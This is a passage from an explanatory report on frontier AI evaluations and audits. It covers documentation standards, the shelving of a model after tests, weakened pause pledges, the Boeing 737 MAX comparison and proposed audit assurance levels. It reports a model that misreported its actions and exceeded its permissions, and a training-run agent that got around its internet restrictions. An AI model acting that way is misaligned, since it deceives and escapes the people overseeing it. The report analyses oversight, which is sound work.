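All three would make evaluations easier to check, but a developer can fully document a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only how complete the documentation is.

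Audits of other software have already become compliance exercises. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of programs that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. It finds that an audit can arguably comply with a standard without achieving what the standard's creators intended, and can lend credibility to inadequate software. It also cites research finding that audits under New York City's law on AI hiring tools could meet the legal requirements while assessing bias incompletely.

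A reporting standard is therefore most useful if someone reads the answers critically. The AI Office could do this for the model reports it receives and ask developers for any missing falsification conditions before they run their next tests.

### Decisions that evaluation changed

In the clearest case of a test stopping a release, the developer ran the test itself. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done and exceeding its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

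Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authorised limits. The model had improved in other ways, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, so it had something to lose by cancelling the launch. By the test above, this evaluation was more than a compliance exercise.

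The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about how OpenAI usually makes decisions. The company was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend. Jain did not quantify "the bar" in published remarks, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would reject another model with the same scores. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it further to reward the right behaviour. The tests stopped only that release, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

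The best-documented effects of outside tests are repairs. Developers fixed problems that UK AISI and CAISI had found before release, and Anthropic quickly fixed a monitoring bug that METR had discovered. But a repair is usually much easier than cancelling a launch, so it is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if an outsider found a problem it could not fix in time. Outsiders may also have caused delays that confidentiality agreements keep secret.

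OpenAI's staff can test a model early and report directly to the company's decision-makers, which few outside evaluators can do. The weakness of these internal tests is that OpenAI also sets the threshold, runs the test and chooses whether to publish the result. An outside evaluator could check that OpenAI applied the same threshold to the next model.

OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, but because of an incident, not an evaluation. Mint reports that an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

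By contrast, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

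A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most advanced models may end up with companies that take fewer precautions. But under the change, the same alarming result could lead Anthropic to pause when it is well ahead and to continue development when it is not. The evaluation would then have the least effect on that decision in a close race, when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest.

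The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Evaluations still lead to repairs and have stopped at least one launch, but these changes have made them less likely to trigger the most costly decision, which is to stop developing more capable models.

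### The Boeing 737 MAX

Critics of compliance exercises often cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, records that both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

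The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees, under a programme that Congress had mandated. Business Jet Traveler reports that the House Transportation Committee found several cases in which these employees did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own experts.

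AI developers are in a similar position. Their own employees do most of the testing, know the product best and work for a company with a launch date to meet. The Boeing case also shows that good information inside a company helps little if nobody has to pass it on or act on it.

The comparison with Boeing fails partly because AI developers have less oversight when they release a model. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. A developer that approves its own model is making its own decision, without authority delegated by a regulator.

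Aircraft engineers also had established ways to recognise the danger of relying on one sensor, whereas AI evaluators often lack an agreed test for the danger they are looking for. Even a more honest or better supervised developer might therefore miss it. After an air crash, investigators can usually find the cause and regulators can ground the fleet, but misuse of a model may go unnoticed, and no one can recall downloaded weights.

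The case also does not show that routine certification is worthless. The committee called the two crashes extraordinary partly because aviation safety had advanced so much over the previous two decades. The same system of rules and checks had been in place for much of that time.

### The case for imperfect procedures

A weak procedure can still be worth having. Reed and colleagues could criticise the three reports because the developers had published them, and they found less to examine at companies that had released little or nothing. Written records let regulators compare a company's conduct with its promises. A court may also use them to examine why a developer went ahead after a test revealed a danger.

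Legal duties can raise minimum standards too. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. The deadlines may not have been the only cause, and the Institute still found the frameworks had "weak teeth". But once a duty exists, legislators and regulators can tighten it without arguing again that it should exist.

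*Auditing of AI* (2024) argues that false assurance can be worse than none, because safety audits in general can turn into box-ticking and increase the risk of accidents by making people feel safe. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes financial audits that became "ceremonial".

For example, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer plans to release it gradually, which would prevent the harm half the time. The risk of harm is then 5%. The developer adds a test that catches 20% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, there is still about an 8% chance that it is dangerous.

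If the developer still releases the model gradually, the overall risk falls to 4%. But if the developer takes the pass as a reason to release the model to everyone at once, the risk rises to 8%, because the test misses 8 of the original 10 percentage points of risk and nothing else prevents the harm. With an immediate release, the test would have to catch more than half of dangerous models to make the public safer.

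Whether a weak evaluation does good or harm depends heavily on how much people relax after a pass. Legislators can also decide that a problem no longer needs their attention once it is audited every year. The case for starting with a weak duty to evaluate is strongest when everyone can see how little the evaluator checked.

### Four levels of assurance

To make this visible, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. These are separate from the three Access Levels described earlier, which cover only what the evaluator can see.

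| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months, testing one system through an interface, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Hidden abilities, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
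| AAL-3: high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous checks of hardware, staff and sites, some unannounced | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

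The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, its authors expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year, and the two highest levels to need heavy investment and at least another year. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and may benefit if developers buy more audits.

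The levels would help most in reducing false assurance. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and the paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit. A developer could no longer present three weeks of testing through an interface as a full inspection. Conclusions would also expire when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, for example if the developer gave the model new tools.

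AAL-2 would address several of the reasons a test can change nothing. Auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations, look for cherry-picking and check that the model they examined was the one customers received. They would also read records of release decisions. In one of the paper's sample conclusions, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

Confirming that a developer followed its release rule is useful only if the rule could have stopped the release. An auditor at AAL-4 could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed a rule that allows every release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies, so a good auditor would probably criticise such a rule. The level would not reveal the problem, because it measures confidence in the findings,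 not whether anyone must act on them.

Auditors could fix this by publishing, next to the assurance level, which result would have delayed or changed the release and when the developer committed to that consequence. If the developer had made no such commitment, the auditor would have to write that no result was certain to affect the decision, which the developer would find awkward to advertise even next to a high assurance level.
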